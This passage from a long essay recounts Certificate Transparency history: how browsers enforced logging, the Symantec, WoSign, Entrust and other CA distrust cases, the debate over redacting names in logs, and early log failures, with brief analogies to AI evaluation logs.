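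Stark and colleagues attribute the low error rate partly to how few organisations had to act. Once a CA put SCTs into its certificates, all its customers complied without doing anything. Few site owners had tried public key pinning, which they had to set up correctly themselves.

The gradual introduction also exposed faults while they affected few sites. In September 2016, soon after Chrome began enforcing the rule for Symantec, several popular sites stopped working because they had accidentally chosen an option to shorten the names sent to the logs, and Chrome rejected the resulting SCTs. CT errors reached 1.2% of all certificate errors that week but fell to 0.3% by mid-October. If a log was faulty, Google could also refuse its new SCTs but keep accepting the old ones, so that existing sites kept working.

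### How refusal put pressure on the CAs

An unlogged certificate fails when a visitor tries to open the site. The owner loses visitors at once and can switch to another CA, which Google's *Certificate Transparency for Site Operators* advises if the current CA does not support logging. GlobalSign began putting SCTs into all its certificates in autumn 2017, before the deadline.

Nobody has to search for unlogged certificates or prove that a CA concealed them, because each site has to present its SCTs to the browser on every new connection. AI models reach users without a similar check, so a developer that left a test out of a log would not automatically lose customers.

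Browser warnings put pressure on CAs even if some users ignore them, because a bank would not accept a certificate if the warning drove away half its customers. But a user who clicks through a warning about a false certificate loses its protection and may give an attacker their password.

### The cost, and who sets the rules

Logging a public certificate publishes the names in it, which some companies opposed. Mistakes by CAs also still break sites. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* reported in December 2025 that 16 CAs had mishandled a move to new logs, and that some or all of the main browsers rejected the certificates they issued.

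The system also gave a few browser makers, above all Google, a great deal of power. Stark and colleagues doubt that CT would have spread without investment from Google and Cloudflare. Google made Chrome, wrote its CT policy and ran several of the logs. For years Chrome also required an SCT from a Google log, a requirement it dropped for certificates issued from 15 April 2022 (O'Brien 2022, *Chrome CT Policy Update*). Many sites also depended on particular logs. If Google had disqualified one of its own logs and one of Symantec's in February 2018, 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites would have needed new certificates or fresh SCTs.

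CAs could object in public, but Google made the decision. In 2016, for example, Beattie suggested that a CA could log one certificate covering a customer's group of domains instead of every certificate issued under it. Google refused, because the individual certificates would have stayed hidden.

Other software makers still rely on Google's work. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) tells log operators to apply through Google's programme, although Mozilla may still reject logs independently. In June 2026, DigiCert's *Use only current Google-provided Certificate Transparency Enforcement Libraries* warned Android developers that changes to Google's log lists would break third-party CT checks in their apps, so developers would have to use the check built into Android 16 and later.

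Apple has its own log programme, so Google does not control the whole system. But a CA that wants its certificates to work everywhere has to follow two policies and two lists of logs. Hardenize criticised this when Apple's policy diverged from Chrome's, and suggested a single policy for all browsers.

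## 2015 to 2025: what the logs exposed, and how browsers punished the issuers

When Mozilla removed DigiNotar in 2011, attackers had already been using one of its false certificates for weeks. Once CAs began logging certificates, anyone could look for signs of trouble earlier. Between 2015 and 2025, browser makers withdrew trust from Symantec, WoSign, StartCom, Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, usually in stages. The Symantec case began with searches of the logs, and log timestamps proved part of the case against WoSign. Google's announcements about Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock rely on the companies' own incident reports, and the logs served mainly to date their certificates.

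### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a Symantec brand, issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the CT logs, according to *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). It was for an EV certificate, the only kind that Chrome already expected CAs to log, and was valid for one day. Google blocked the precertificate's key in Chrome and had no reason to believe that users were at risk.

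According to SecurityWeek, Symantec replied that its quality assurance staff had made the certificate for internal testing and that it had endangered nobody. The company's first report listed 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, made without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) says Google then used the logs to find several more with "a few minutes of work", and sent them to the other root programs on 6 October. Six days later Symantec announced another 164 certificates, covering 76 domains, and 2,458 certificates for domain names that nobody had ever registered.

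The logs could have shown only part of this, because CAs did not yet have to log ordinary certificates. Even with a complete log, no domain owner would have spotted the 2,458 certificates, because they were for unregistered names. Finding such certificates requires someone to search the log for names that are not registered.

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of Symantec's failures and replies, gives the company's explanation. Most of the certificates came from an old testing practice that the industry's rules had forbidden since April 2014. Some testers also had tools that bypassed review, and staff who checked requests skipped steps for colleagues. Symantec dismissed three employees and maintained that none of the certificates had left its network. Mozilla found that hard to reconcile with the presence of a certificate for www.google.com in a public log.

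Google penalized Symantec by requiring it to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. Chrome might show visitors a warning if a site used a newly issued Symantec certificate that wasn't logged. Google also asked why Symantec's own audit had missed certificates that outsiders could find, and required an outside audit. The auditors had to check whether employees could have obtained the certificates' private keys, and whether Symantec's internal records were protected from tampering.

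Symantec was slow to accept some of the rules of logging. In February 2016 it issued a precertificate that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function the rules no longer allowed, and at first seemed to argue that a bad precertificate was not misissuance. Mozilla disagreed, because RFC 6962 treats misissuing a precertificate as equivalent to misissuing the final certificate, and Symantec later conceded.

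### 127 certificates or 30,000

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported suspicious certificates he had found in the logs to Mozilla's policy mailing list. The certificates came from several CAs and had words such as "test" or "example" in their names. Symantec traced 127 certificates to CrossCert, a Korean company that checked applicants and approved certificates on Symantec's behalf. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's issuing system, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

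Symantec had three other partners with the same power: Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur. Nothing in their certificates showed which company had approved them, so no one could determine the size of the problem from the logs alone. Symantec relied on outside audits to supervise the partners, and several were badly deficient. CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money. Certsuperior's auditor found an insecure network and untrusted staff who could issue certificates. Certisur's audit did not cover the Baseline Requirements, the industry's common rules for website certificates.

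Symantec closed the partner programme. It said it would recheck more than 10,000 certificates that CrossCert had approved and more than 20,000 from the other three partners. In March, Google announced that the number of misissued certificates had grown from 127 to "at least 30,000". Symantec called this exaggerated and misleading. In a statement SecurityWeek published, it put the number at "127 certificates – not 30,000" and said they had harmed no consumers.

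Symantec counted 127 confirmed cases, while Google's figure of 30,000 was roughly the total number of certificates the four partners had approved. Nobody showed that most of these broke the rules, so Google's wording went beyond the evidence. But Symantec could not show that they had been properly issued. CrossCert had kept incomplete records of the telephone calls it made to verify customers, and Symantec relied on the other partners' own records of their work.

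CT could not settle the dispute because a log holds the certificate but not the evidence behind its approval. An AI safety log that recorded only the approval of a release would have the same gap.

### Removing one of the largest CAs

In January 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates. Its share had since fallen, but its certificates still accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox. Google thought this figure overstated the likely disruption, because it gave most weight to busy sites that could easily replace their certificates. Even so, Google rejected immediate removal because it would have broken many sites whose owners had done nothing wrong and led users to ignore warnings. If only one browser acted, users would blame that browser. Some older devices also recognised only long-established CAs, several of which Symantec had bought.

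Google first planned to lower the maximum lifetime of Symantec's certificates from 33 months to nine, in steps with each version of Chrome, and to stop showing the EV name for at least a year. Site owners found this confusing. One developer pointed out that although the process might look gradual to Google, each site would break on a single day.

In *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, written for Mozilla, Markham (2017) classed six of Symantec's failures as major. Besides the test certificates and CrossCert, they included the case of a CA that the bank UniCredit ran under Symantec's authority. That CA kept issuing faulty certificates for months without a proper audit.

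Symantec replied in the same discussion by pointing to its size, claiming to secure more than 80% of the world's e-commerce transactions. It said some customers had devices built to accept only its certificates, so switching to another issuer would mean rewriting the devices' software. It added that others would need months or even years just to plan a move, and that many large organisations did not let their staff explain this in public. Symantec offered an outside audit of all its active EV certificates if Google would keep showing the names. The customers' difficulties were plausible, but outsiders had only Symantec's word for how many customers faced them.

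Members of the Chrome team met Symantec on 12 May, according to an update that Markham forwarded. At the end of July Google settled on a different plan, which Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out for site owners:

- By 1 December 2017, Symantec would hand the issuing of certificates to systems run by DigiCert. Chrome would not trust anything the old systems issued after that date.
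- In April 2018, Chrome 66 would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before 1 June 2016.
- In October 2018, Chrome 70 would reject all remaining certificates from the old systems, apart from a small number issued by separately run and audited CAs.

Google's earlier penalty on Symantec took effect in June 2016. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) explains that outsiders could see much more of what Symantec issued after that date. Chrome therefore started by removing the older certificates, which outsiders knew least about. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records that Chrome 65 began rejecting certificates issued late from the old systems, and Chrome 66 removed those issued before June 2016.

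One participant in Mozilla's discussion suggested treating Symantec's older certificates more leniently if the company logged all of them. If anyone found an unlogged one, the penalty would apply immediately. Browsers did not adopt the idea, but it would have given Symantec a reason to disclose them all.

Google's plan required Symantec to have an independent partner issue its certificates while it rebuilt its own systems. Symantec chose DigiCert, then decided to sell it its certificate business instead of rebuilding. The sale ended Symantec's role as a CA, but Symantec received $950 million plus a 30% stake in DigiCert's common stock, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017).

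### WoSign's false dates

WoSign, a Chinese CA, came under investigation in August 2016, between Symantec's two scandals. GitHub, which hosts software code, told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of its domains without permission. Google and Mozilla investigated in public with outside researchers. Their most serious finding was that WoSign had falsified dates.

The industry banned new SHA-1 certificates starting 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced this by checking a certificate's "not before" date, the start of its validity, which the CA sets itself. A CA could get around the ban by backdating a certificate to December 2015.

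Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* shows that WoSign backdated three certificates. They were dated 20 December 2015, China time, but contained signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from 4, 5 and 18 January 2016. A CA obtains embedded SCTs before it signs the finished certificate, so WoSign must have signed the third one on or after 18 January.

The evidence against the rest was circumstantial. Mozilla examined 939 SHA-1 certificates with the same expiry date. WoSign had dated nearly all of them on working days in China, which suggested that its employees issued them by hand. But 62 were dated 20 December, a Sunday that was not a working day in China. Some also had a twin that used the newer SHA-256. One twin was dated 5 January, and its SCT was issued 17 seconds after the SCT in the supposedly older SHA-1 certificate.

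Mozilla put the total at about 67 certificates. WoSign's final report covered 64. WoSign described 47 of these as "normal SHA-1 orders", attributed six to a software fault, said nine were harmless because it had issued them on 31 December, and linked two to a service run by StartCom, an Israeli CA. According to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, WoSign first denied the allegations and then admitted backdating 64 certificates.

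Some evidence came from outside the logs. Researchers told Mozilla that they had changed one setting in a request to StartCom's service and received a new certificate signed by WoSign, which used SHA-1 and was dated 20 December 2015. Mozilla also suspected StartCom of backdating a certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments company. That certificate had appeared in a Google log in June 2016, according to The Register (2016).

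### Faulty checks and a concealed takeover

Applicants, not people reading the logs, discovered the flaws in WoSign's domain checks. In June 2015 Stephen Schrauger applied for a certificate for med.ucf.edu, part of a university site, and accidentally included www.ucf.edu. WoSign approved both. Schrauger then used his control of one address under github.io to obtain certificates for github.com and github.io themselves. Once an applicant had passed the check for one domain, WoSign's system let them add any other to the order.

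An employee noticed the GitHub certificates the next day and WoSign revoked them, but it treated the case as an oddity and did not investigate further. It did not fix the fault until August. Nearly a year later it still had not revoked the university certificate. WoSign eventually listed 33 certificates affected by this fault and a related one.

Another flaw let applicants choose which network port WoSign contacted to check that they controlled a site. On a shared computer, an ordinary user can usually run a program on a high-numbered port without controlling the website. A researcher used such a port to get a certificate for a university. WoSign listed 72 certificates that had relied on unusual ports, but conceded that the list might be incomplete because its system had not recorded the port directly.

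The certificates would not have revealed these faults. GitHub could have found the certificate for github.com in the logs if WoSign had logged it, but *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) does not say how GitHub learned of the certificate.

WoSign had also bought StartCom without telling the browser makers. Feisty Duck, a security publisher, reported that a former StartCom employee had said publicly that WoSign now owned the company. Mozilla had a Hebrew-speaking lawyer check Israeli company records, which showed that WoSign had completed the purchase on 1 November 2015. WoSign called the deal an "equity investment" and said the companies were independent, although WoSign's chief executive was StartCom's sole director. Whalley reports that WoSign had replaced StartCom's staff, policies and issuing systems with its own.

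*WoSign and StartCom* (Markham, 2016), published on 26 September 2016, set out the evidence of backdating and proposed a penalty. Browser makers then acted against both companies. From version 56, Chrome rejected their certificates issued after 21 October 2016. It temporarily accepted older ones if they met Chrome's CT policy or belonged to domains on a list of known customers, but Google planned to phase out these exceptions. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* treated the backdating as the most serious offence. Apple announced similar measures.

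### A cut-off that backdating cannot evade

Firefox enforced the October cut-off using certificates' "not before" dates, even though WoSign had just been caught falsifying those dates. Mozilla relied on a threat to permanently revoke all trust if it discovered any more backdating.

By 2024 Google had a better method, which uses the SCTs that every public certificate needs anyway. For a CA under sanction, Chrome compares the time of a certificate's earliest SCT with the cut-off. If the SCT is from before the cut-off, the certificate works until it expires. Otherwise, Chrome shows a full-page warning.

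Suppose the cut-off is the end of 11 November, and the CA signs a certificate on 20 November but dates it 1 November. An honestly run log stamps the SCT with 20 November, so Chrome rejects the certificate. The CA cannot change the SCT's timestamp, because the log signed it. It also cannot reuse an SCT from an older certificate, because the log's signature covers the older certificate's contents.

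To cheat, the CA would need only one log operator willing to sign a false time, because Chrome goes by the earliest SCT. But the log would also have to add the certificate to its tree, where the entry would appear much later than its timestamp and the log's merge delay allowed. Anyone who had kept up with the log could show this.

A CA could also collect SCTs before the cut-off for certificates it meant to finish later, though it would have to know the names and keys in advance. Google openly allows site owners to do something similar by getting a new certificate from the CA just before the cut-off and using it until it expires.

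### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, lost Chrome's trust in 2024 without any known attack or forged certificate for a famous site. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024), published hours before Google's decision, traced Entrust's persistent problems back to 2020. Google traced them back more than six years.

CAs must publicly report their rule violations, explain the cause and say how they will prevent a repeat. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, argues that Entrust repeatedly failed to do this properly. It broke the Baseline Requirements, in some cases wilfully. Its reports were often late and incomplete, and it tended to blame outside forces. Browser makers and other participants gave it a chance to respond to the whole record, and a second chance when its first report fell short. Google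 found the second report better on the surface but too similar to earlier promises Entrust had not kept.

Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, telling customers there had been "no security implications" to the events behind the decision. Google had not accused Entrust of endangering a particular site. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) instead requires a CA to offer Chrome's users more value than the risk of keeping it. The argument has some force, because a CA that can't explain its small mistakes may be unable to prevent a large one. But it depends on Google's judgement about the future, which is harder to check than a false date.

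Chrome's cut-off for Entrust was 11 November 2024. Mozilla announced its decision to distrust Entrust on 31 July, according to PPC Land's *Chrome and Mozilla to distrust Entrust TLS certificates in late 2024* (2024). DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, lists Apple's cut-off as 15 November and Mozilla's as 30 November. An Entrust certificate logged on 20 November would therefore have worked in Firefox but not in Chrome.

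On 30 May 2025 Google announced the same treatment for Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telecommunications company, and Netlock, a Hungarian CA. Chrome 139 and later reject their certificates if the earliest SCT is dated after 31 July 2025. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress, in nearly the same words as for Entrust. It names no particular incident, so readers can't judge from it whether the two CAs deserved the same penalty as each other or as Entrust.

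| Case | Main failure | Main evidence | Penalty in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, 2015 | Unauthorised test certificates | Logs, then Symantec's audits | Log every certificate from June 2016 |
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | Backdating, faulty checks, hidden takeover | SCTs, applicants' reports, company records | Reject new certificates after 21 October 2016, phase out old ones |
| Symantec, 2017 | Poorly supervised partners | Logs, then audits and Symantec's answers | Phase out all certificates from its old systems by October 2018 |
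| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated violations and broken promises | Public incident reports | Reject certificates with a first SCT after 11 November 2024 |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated violations and broken promises | Public incident reports | Reject certificates with a first SCT after 31 July 2025 |

### Whether Symantec was too big to punish

Symantec got more time than WoSign because it was larger. Google published its decision on WoSign ten days after the cut-off, although Mozilla had proposed a penalty in September. Almost 13 months passed between Google's first plan for Symantec and the release of Chrome 66. Google had at one point proposed removing the oldest certificates in August 2017, and Mozilla had proposed December.

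Several participants in Mozilla's discussion objected to the delay. Alex Gaynor argued that CAs should not be rewarded for dragging out the process, and that four months was enough for any organisation to replace a certificate. Another participant accused Symantec of playing "too big to fail". David Ross recalled that the world had not ended when browsers dropped DigiNotar. Jakob Bohm replied that DigiNotar had served one country, while Symantec served the whole world.

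Mozilla could have acted against Symantec before Google did. J.C. Jones saw little benefit, because Chrome's many users would remain exposed and Mozilla would have to explain for five months why some sites worked only in Chrome. Vincent Lynch, who worked for a seller of Symantec certificates, also favoured a common date. By this reasoning, the browser with the most users in effect sets the timetable for the others.

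But Symantec's size did not save its CA business. All customers with certificates from its old systems eventually had to replace them, whereas Entrust's customers could keep theirs until they expired. The delay protected both the customers and the company, and the two motives are hard to separate.

### Whether the penalties were consistent

eWeek's *Google Threatens to Distrust Symantec SSL/TLS Certificates* reported Symantec's complaint that Google had singled it out although all major CAs had misissued certificates. Others had made similar mistakes. After Ayer's post, Rowley (2017), in *Test Certificates*, searched the logs on behalf of DigiCert and listed 663 test certificates from various CAs. Rowley withdrew most of the list later that day, because the rules allowed certificates that merely carried a note saying they were for testing. Only some issued under the Verizon name were improper.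 A word search can find suspect certificates, but someone who knows the rules has to examine them.

A CA's response after discovery often mattered more than its original mistake. Symantec and another CA, IdenTrust, had both signed links that made browsers trust certificates from a US government system, parts of which had no audits. IdenTrust revoked its link about a week after Mozilla raised the problem, while Symantec left its link in place until it expired. Comodo had kept Mozilla's trust in 2011 by reporting its break-in promptly. This gives CAs a reason to be candid, but it also makes penalties depend on how convincing a root program finds their explanations.

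Mozilla itself was not always consistent. In April 2017 Markham dropped a complaint about missing audits of some CAs under Symantec's authority. Sleevi objected that Mozilla had recently demanded such audits from DigiCert for CAs in Belgium, and Markham reopened the matter. Mozilla also admitted that it had received audit reports critical of Symantec in earlier years without objecting, and decided it could not fairly punish the company for those reports alone.

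By April 2017, Google and Apple were the only customers still running their own CAs under a Symantec programme for large companies. The final plan exempted separately run and audited CAs, which probably covered both. The exemption had a technical justification, since Symantec's staff did not issue those certificates, but Google was deciding on an exemption that benefited Google.

### What staged removal spared

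A site with an old Symantec certificate had about eight months to replace it, between Google's final decision and Chrome 66. From October 2017, Chrome also showed alerts in its developer tools. But anyone who replaced an old certificate with another from Symantec's old systems had to replace it again before Chrome 70.

WoSign's and StartCom's customers fared worse. Google acknowledged that it could not keep all their existing certificates working and that some would fail in Chrome 56. A former StartCom customer complained in the Symantec discussion that Google had punished site owners for the company's lies and that American CAs charged more than ten times as much.

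A cut-off by SCT date avoids most of this damage. No certificate stops working early, and the owner only has to choose another CA at the next renewal. Companies that use the CA internally can set Chrome to keep trusting it, and administrators can simulate the change beforehand.

However, users stay exposed to any bad certificates the CA logged before the deadline. That was a reasonable risk with Entrust, because nobody had shown that its existing certificates were false. Sparing existing certificates would have been a poor choice for DigiNotar, because the false Google certificate would have kept working.

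## The dispute over hiding names in the web's logs

Logging a certificate publishes every website name in it. This reveals nothing new about a bank's home page. But companies also use certificates from public CAs on servers that only their staff can reach, and outsiders can tell what such a server is for from a name like payroll-test.example.com.

Between 2014 and 2017, CAs, browser makers and other engineers argued over redaction, which would have let a CA log a certificate with part of the name left out. The question became urgent in 2016 because Google's sanctions required Symantec to log every new certificate starting in June. That March, in *Policy Discussion*, Sleevi (2016) asked Chrome's CT mailing list what the browser should accept.

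### What companies wanted to keep private

Sanjay Modi of Symantec replied that customers in finance, technology and retail used public certificates on internal websites and test systems. A company can set up a private CA for these instead, but it has to install that CA's root certificate on every device. Peter Bowen, another participant, pointed out that employees bring their own laptops, small companies have few IT staff, and some programs keep their own lists of trusted CAs.

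Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, which summarizes the arguments, adds that the logs could expose commercial secrets. A rival could learn of a product before its launch, or count certificates to estimate how many connected cameras a manufacturer had shipped. Redaction would have only partly solved this, because it would not change the number of entries. It would also fail for a product with its own domain. In Mozilla's example, a company called Contoso plans a launch at example.com and gets all its certificates from a CA with "Contoso" in its name. The log entry would connect Contoso to example.com unless the CA hid everything except ".com".

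Opponents doubted that the names were secret in the first place. Eric Mill, a US government employee writing in a personal capacity, listed other ways to discover them, such as scanning the internet or watching DNS requests.

### How quickly strangers read the logs

In April 2018, Scheitle and colleagues tested how quickly others act on names that appear in the logs. They created 11 subdomains with random 12-character names, obtained a certificate for each, and published the names only through the logs. They ran the DNS server for these names, so they could see who looked them up. Each name was first looked up between 73 seconds and just over three minutes after it was logged. Nine of the 11 subdomains received their first web connection within about one to two hours, and the other two took days.

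Some of the visitors were probably harmless. One network that looked up most of the names belonged to a division of Spamhaus, which sells information about online threats. But one machine, in a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, tried 30 ports on the researchers' servers, and they thought it was probably malicious. The experiment recorded reconnaissance but no break-ins.

The logs also help people guess names that are not in them. The researchers took common subdomain names from the logs, combined them with other known domains, and found 18.8 million combinations that existed. A large public list of names lacked 17.7 million of these.

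No scanner reached the servers' IPv6 addresses in 2018. There are far too many IPv6 addresses to try one by one, so names in a log help scanners find servers. *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) reports that in a later experiment the first scanner arrived seven seconds after a certificate was issued, and that about 300 scanners came only after certificates had appeared. However, certificates for subdomains, which redaction was meant to hide, did not attract scanners effectively.

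### One name, before and after

Redaction entered the draft of CT's second version in April 2014. The IETF's working group later moved it to a separate draft, *Certificate Transparency: Domain Label Redaction* (Stradling and Messeri, 2017). It hides labels, the parts of a name between the dots. The certificate itself keeps the full name:

```
In the certificate           top.secret.example.com

In the log:
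  one label hidden           ?.secret.example.com
  two labels hidden          ?.?.example.com
  two labels hashed          ?[hash of top].?[hash of secret].example.com
```

The working group first considered the plain question mark. With that scheme, several finished certificates could match the same log entry, as the IETF's *State of Redaction* (2017) notes. Stradling and Messeri's draft therefore uses a hash:

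hidden label = "?" || BASE32(index || H(keyid_len || keyid || label_len || label))

H is a hash function, and the index identifies which one. The key identifier (keyid) comes from the certificate and usually differs between keys. The other two inputs are lengths, and BASE32 turns the result into letters and digits. With SHA-256, each hidden label becomes a question mark followed by 53 characters. A browser hashes the labels in the finished certificate, checks that they match the redacted ones, and can then verify the log's signature.

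A company that runs a server called "top" can hash that word to check whether an entry refers to it, but a stranger can do the same with "www", "mail" and every word in a dictionary. The key identifier only means that the stranger has to repeat this for each key.

Andrew Ayer suggested adding a random value that the CA would put in the finished certificate but leave out of the log. This would stop strangers from guessing the hidden names, but the domain owner would also need the finished certificate to check a name. An owner looking for a false certificate usually doesn't have it.

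Adam Langley considered having the CA encrypt the hidden labels with a public key that the domain owner had published, so that only the owner could read them. But owners would lose their keys, and a later buyer of the domain could not read the old entries. He also disliked the complexity.

The draft also offers a way to avoid logging individual certificates. A CA can create an intermediate certificate that lets its holder issue other certificates, but only for names under example.com. The CA logs the intermediate certificate, which is marked to show that certificates issued under it need not be logged. The owner of example.com can see that somebody can issue certificates for its names, but not which ones they issue or how many.

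### Whether the owner could still spot a false certificate

Sleevi ruled out unlimited redaction because a CA could then log "*.?.com", which would give a monitor no information. One option was to keep the registered domain and one more label visible, so a CA could log ?.secret.example.com but not ?.example.com.

Symantec objected that most of its customers who had opted out of logging used names like secret.example.com and would have to rename their internal servers. Michael Klieman of Symantec wanted to let customers hide everything to the left of example.com, and argued that this affected only the companies that chose it.

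Sleevi disagreed, because several teams often share a domain. Suppose a company runs www.example.com itself, but an outside firm runs cdn.example.com and orders its own certificates. If ?.example.com appears in a log, the company can't tell whether the outside firm has renewed a certificate or somebody has obtained a false one for the main site, so it has to investigate every such entry. With the full name, a monitor could ignore the renewal and raise an alarm for the false certificate.

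A dishonest CA could exploit this uncertainty, because it would choose which names to hide from the people meant to check on it. It could log a false certificate for www.example.com as ?.example.com, which would look like a certificate for one of the company's private servers.

In response, Ayer proposed requiring the owner's permission in a CAA record, a DNS entry that lists which CAs may issue certificates for a domain. An owner who had not given permission would recognise any redacted entry as a violation. Sleevi liked the idea, but outsiders could not reliably check later whether permission had been given, because the owner might have changed the record since. The requirement also would not help an owner who had allowed redaction to spot a false certificate among the genuine ones.

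Redaction would also have hindered other readers of the logs. Scheitle and colleagues found more than 126,000 names that appeared to imitate five well-known services. In one of them, paypal.com-account-security.money, the registered domain is com-account-security.money, so redaction would have hidden the word "paypal".

### Getting the hidden name back

At the end of April, Sleevi asked what an owner could do about a suspicious redacted entry. The owner could ask the CA for the full certificate, but the CA might refuse, have lost its copy or have gone out of business. Revoking the certificate would not be enough, because much software does not reliably check for revocation.

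A right to see the full names would also create a risk. An attacker who briefly took over a company's website could pose as the owner, request all the hidden names and get a map of the network. Mozilla's summary mentions a proposal to let the certificate's original applicant object to disclosure, but an attacker who had applied for a false certificate could then object and keep it hidden.

Supporters of redaction replied that owners already find unfamiliar certificates in the logs and need a way to deal with them, whether or not the names are redacted. That is true, but an owner who can read the name at least knows which server is at risk and which team to ask.

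Bowen thought owners should not have to reveal more about their networks just to get encryption, and warned that some might leave connections unencrypted instead. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, writing about Let's Encrypt's position, argued that hiding names would give companies privacy and CAs a product to sell, while everybody else would get more complicated software and a weaker check on CAs. Let's Encrypt had logged all of its 1.5 million certificates and did not intend to redact any. Mill expected large IT departments to reflexively hide every name they could.

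### What Chrome decided

In *Name Redaction* (May 2016), Sleevi announced that certificates logged in redacted form would not meet Chrome's policy. Google would treat redacted precertificates as misissued if a CA put them in logs that Chrome trusted. Google did not rule out allowing redaction later if somebody solved the problems raised in the discussion.

Symantec offered redaction anyway and put the redacted entries in a separate log called Deneb. In September, Chrome 53 began rejecting certificates logged this way. Ayer found in *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate* that Chase had chosen redaction for a public rewards site, whose name did not need protecting. United Airlines had made the same mistake but replaced its certificates in time. In its instructions, Symantec recommended full logging for public sites, but said only that browsers "may" show a warning for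 redacted certificates. These cases support Mill's prediction, although poor instructions could also explain them.

The IETF also failed to find a compromise. In November 2016 slides for its *trans* working group, Messeri reported no agreement on what was practical and described CAs and browsers as "both unhappy".

That month the working group also discussed removing whole entries, for instance when a court ordered it. In *How to redact an entry* (2016), Ben Laurie outlined a scheme that would replace an entry with its hash. Paul Wouters asked how a reader could tell whether an entry had been removed because its content was illegal or because a government had ordered a false certificate hidden. Phillip Hallam-Baker replied that anyone who still had the original could prove it had been in the log. But a domain owner would not have a copy of a false certificate unless they had found it before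 the removal.

Stradling and Messeri's draft expired in July 2017. A group of CAs tried to revive redaction that November, before Chrome's general logging requirement took effect, and Tadahiko Ito of Secom, a Japanese CA, wrote a competing draft. In *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*, Stradling offered to resume work only if there was progress on Google's objections and others helped. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, still found no mechanism in CT for removing sensitive information.

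### The workarounds

Companies were left with three main ways to keep a name out of the logs:

- **Wildcard certificates:** A certificate for *.example.com covers topsecret.example.com without naming it. It hides only the leftmost label, so *.topsecret.example.com would give the secret away, as Entrust (2016) pointed out. Companies often use one wildcard certificate on many servers, and a thief who steals its key from one of them can impersonate the others. The rules also forbid wildcards in EV certificates.
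- **Private CAs:** Their certificates remained exempt from logging. Hoffman-Andrews worried that more employers would then be able to intercept their staff's private browsing, because a device that trusts the company's CA will accept its certificates for other sites too.
- **Enterprise exemptions:** A company can switch off Chrome's check for its own domains on devices it manages, but customers and staff with their own devices still see warnings.

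For a product launch, Mozilla suggests using a wildcard during testing and replacing it with an ordinary certificate on the day of the announcement.

### A test for hidden fields

The dispute suggests that a public log can hide a field only if no monitor needs it to detect a breach. In CT, most domain owners have to read the name to recognise a false certificate, so hiding it fails this test. The same test would apply to the details of an AI evaluation.

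A company with a complete record of its certificates could still recognise a redacted entry by its serial number or public key. Ayer thought a company that was confident in its records might reasonably allow redaction. But many owners have no such record, and the log is also used by people who never had one, including those looking for phishing sites.

Wildcards hide individual server names but pass the test more easily. Bowen argued that outsiders learn no more from *.example.com than from ?.example.com. But the owner learns more from the wildcard entry, because it shows everything the certificate covers, while the redacted entry hides the single name it stands for.

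It is also hard to predict which fields monitors will need. According to Mozilla's summary, several CAs failed to check names properly and issued certificates for names containing spaces or other forbidden characters. People found these errors by reading the names in full.

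## 2016 to 2026: how logs and monitors failed, and what was proved about them

A domain owner can find a false certificate only if the logs keep it and somebody reads them properly. Logs failed more than twenty times between 2016 and 2025, mostly by accident. Browsers coped because every certificate needs signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from more than one log. Monitors also failed, but their failures were harder to notice because nobody in the CT system is responsible for checking them.

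### A late log

On 16 October 2016, Google's automated checks flagged a problem at Aviator, one of its own logs. Five days later, Hadfield (2016) reported in *Google Aviator incident under investigation* that a backlog had built up over three days. The time Aviator took to add a certificate had risen from about 1.5 hours to 26.2 hours, which exceeded its maximum merge delay. Such a delay gives an attacker more time to use a false certificate undetected.

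Chrome's team did not disqualify Aviator. *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* argues that logs run by Venafi and DigiCert had kept their status after single incidents, and that operators need room for occasional mistakes. It also predicts that some people would see the decision as favouring a Google log. Aviator stopped accepting certificates on 1 December 2016.

### An exposed signing key

On the evening of 2 May 2020, an intruder broke into the system that managed DigiCert's CT Log 2, using a newly published flaw in Salt, a program for administering servers. DigiCert discovered the break-in the next day. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, thought the intruder had probably not taken the log's signing key, because the intruder had openly run other programs on the machines and would have needed to know how to request the key. But DigiCert could not rule out theft,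 so it assumed the key was stolen and closed the log to new certificates.

Someone who steals a log's key can sign SCTs for certificates that never enter the log, and can put any date on those SCTs. Rowley therefore looked for the last tree head signed before the attack, which dated from 5 pm on 2 May. That tree head covered everything the log had published by then, and DigiCert treated later SCTs as suspect.

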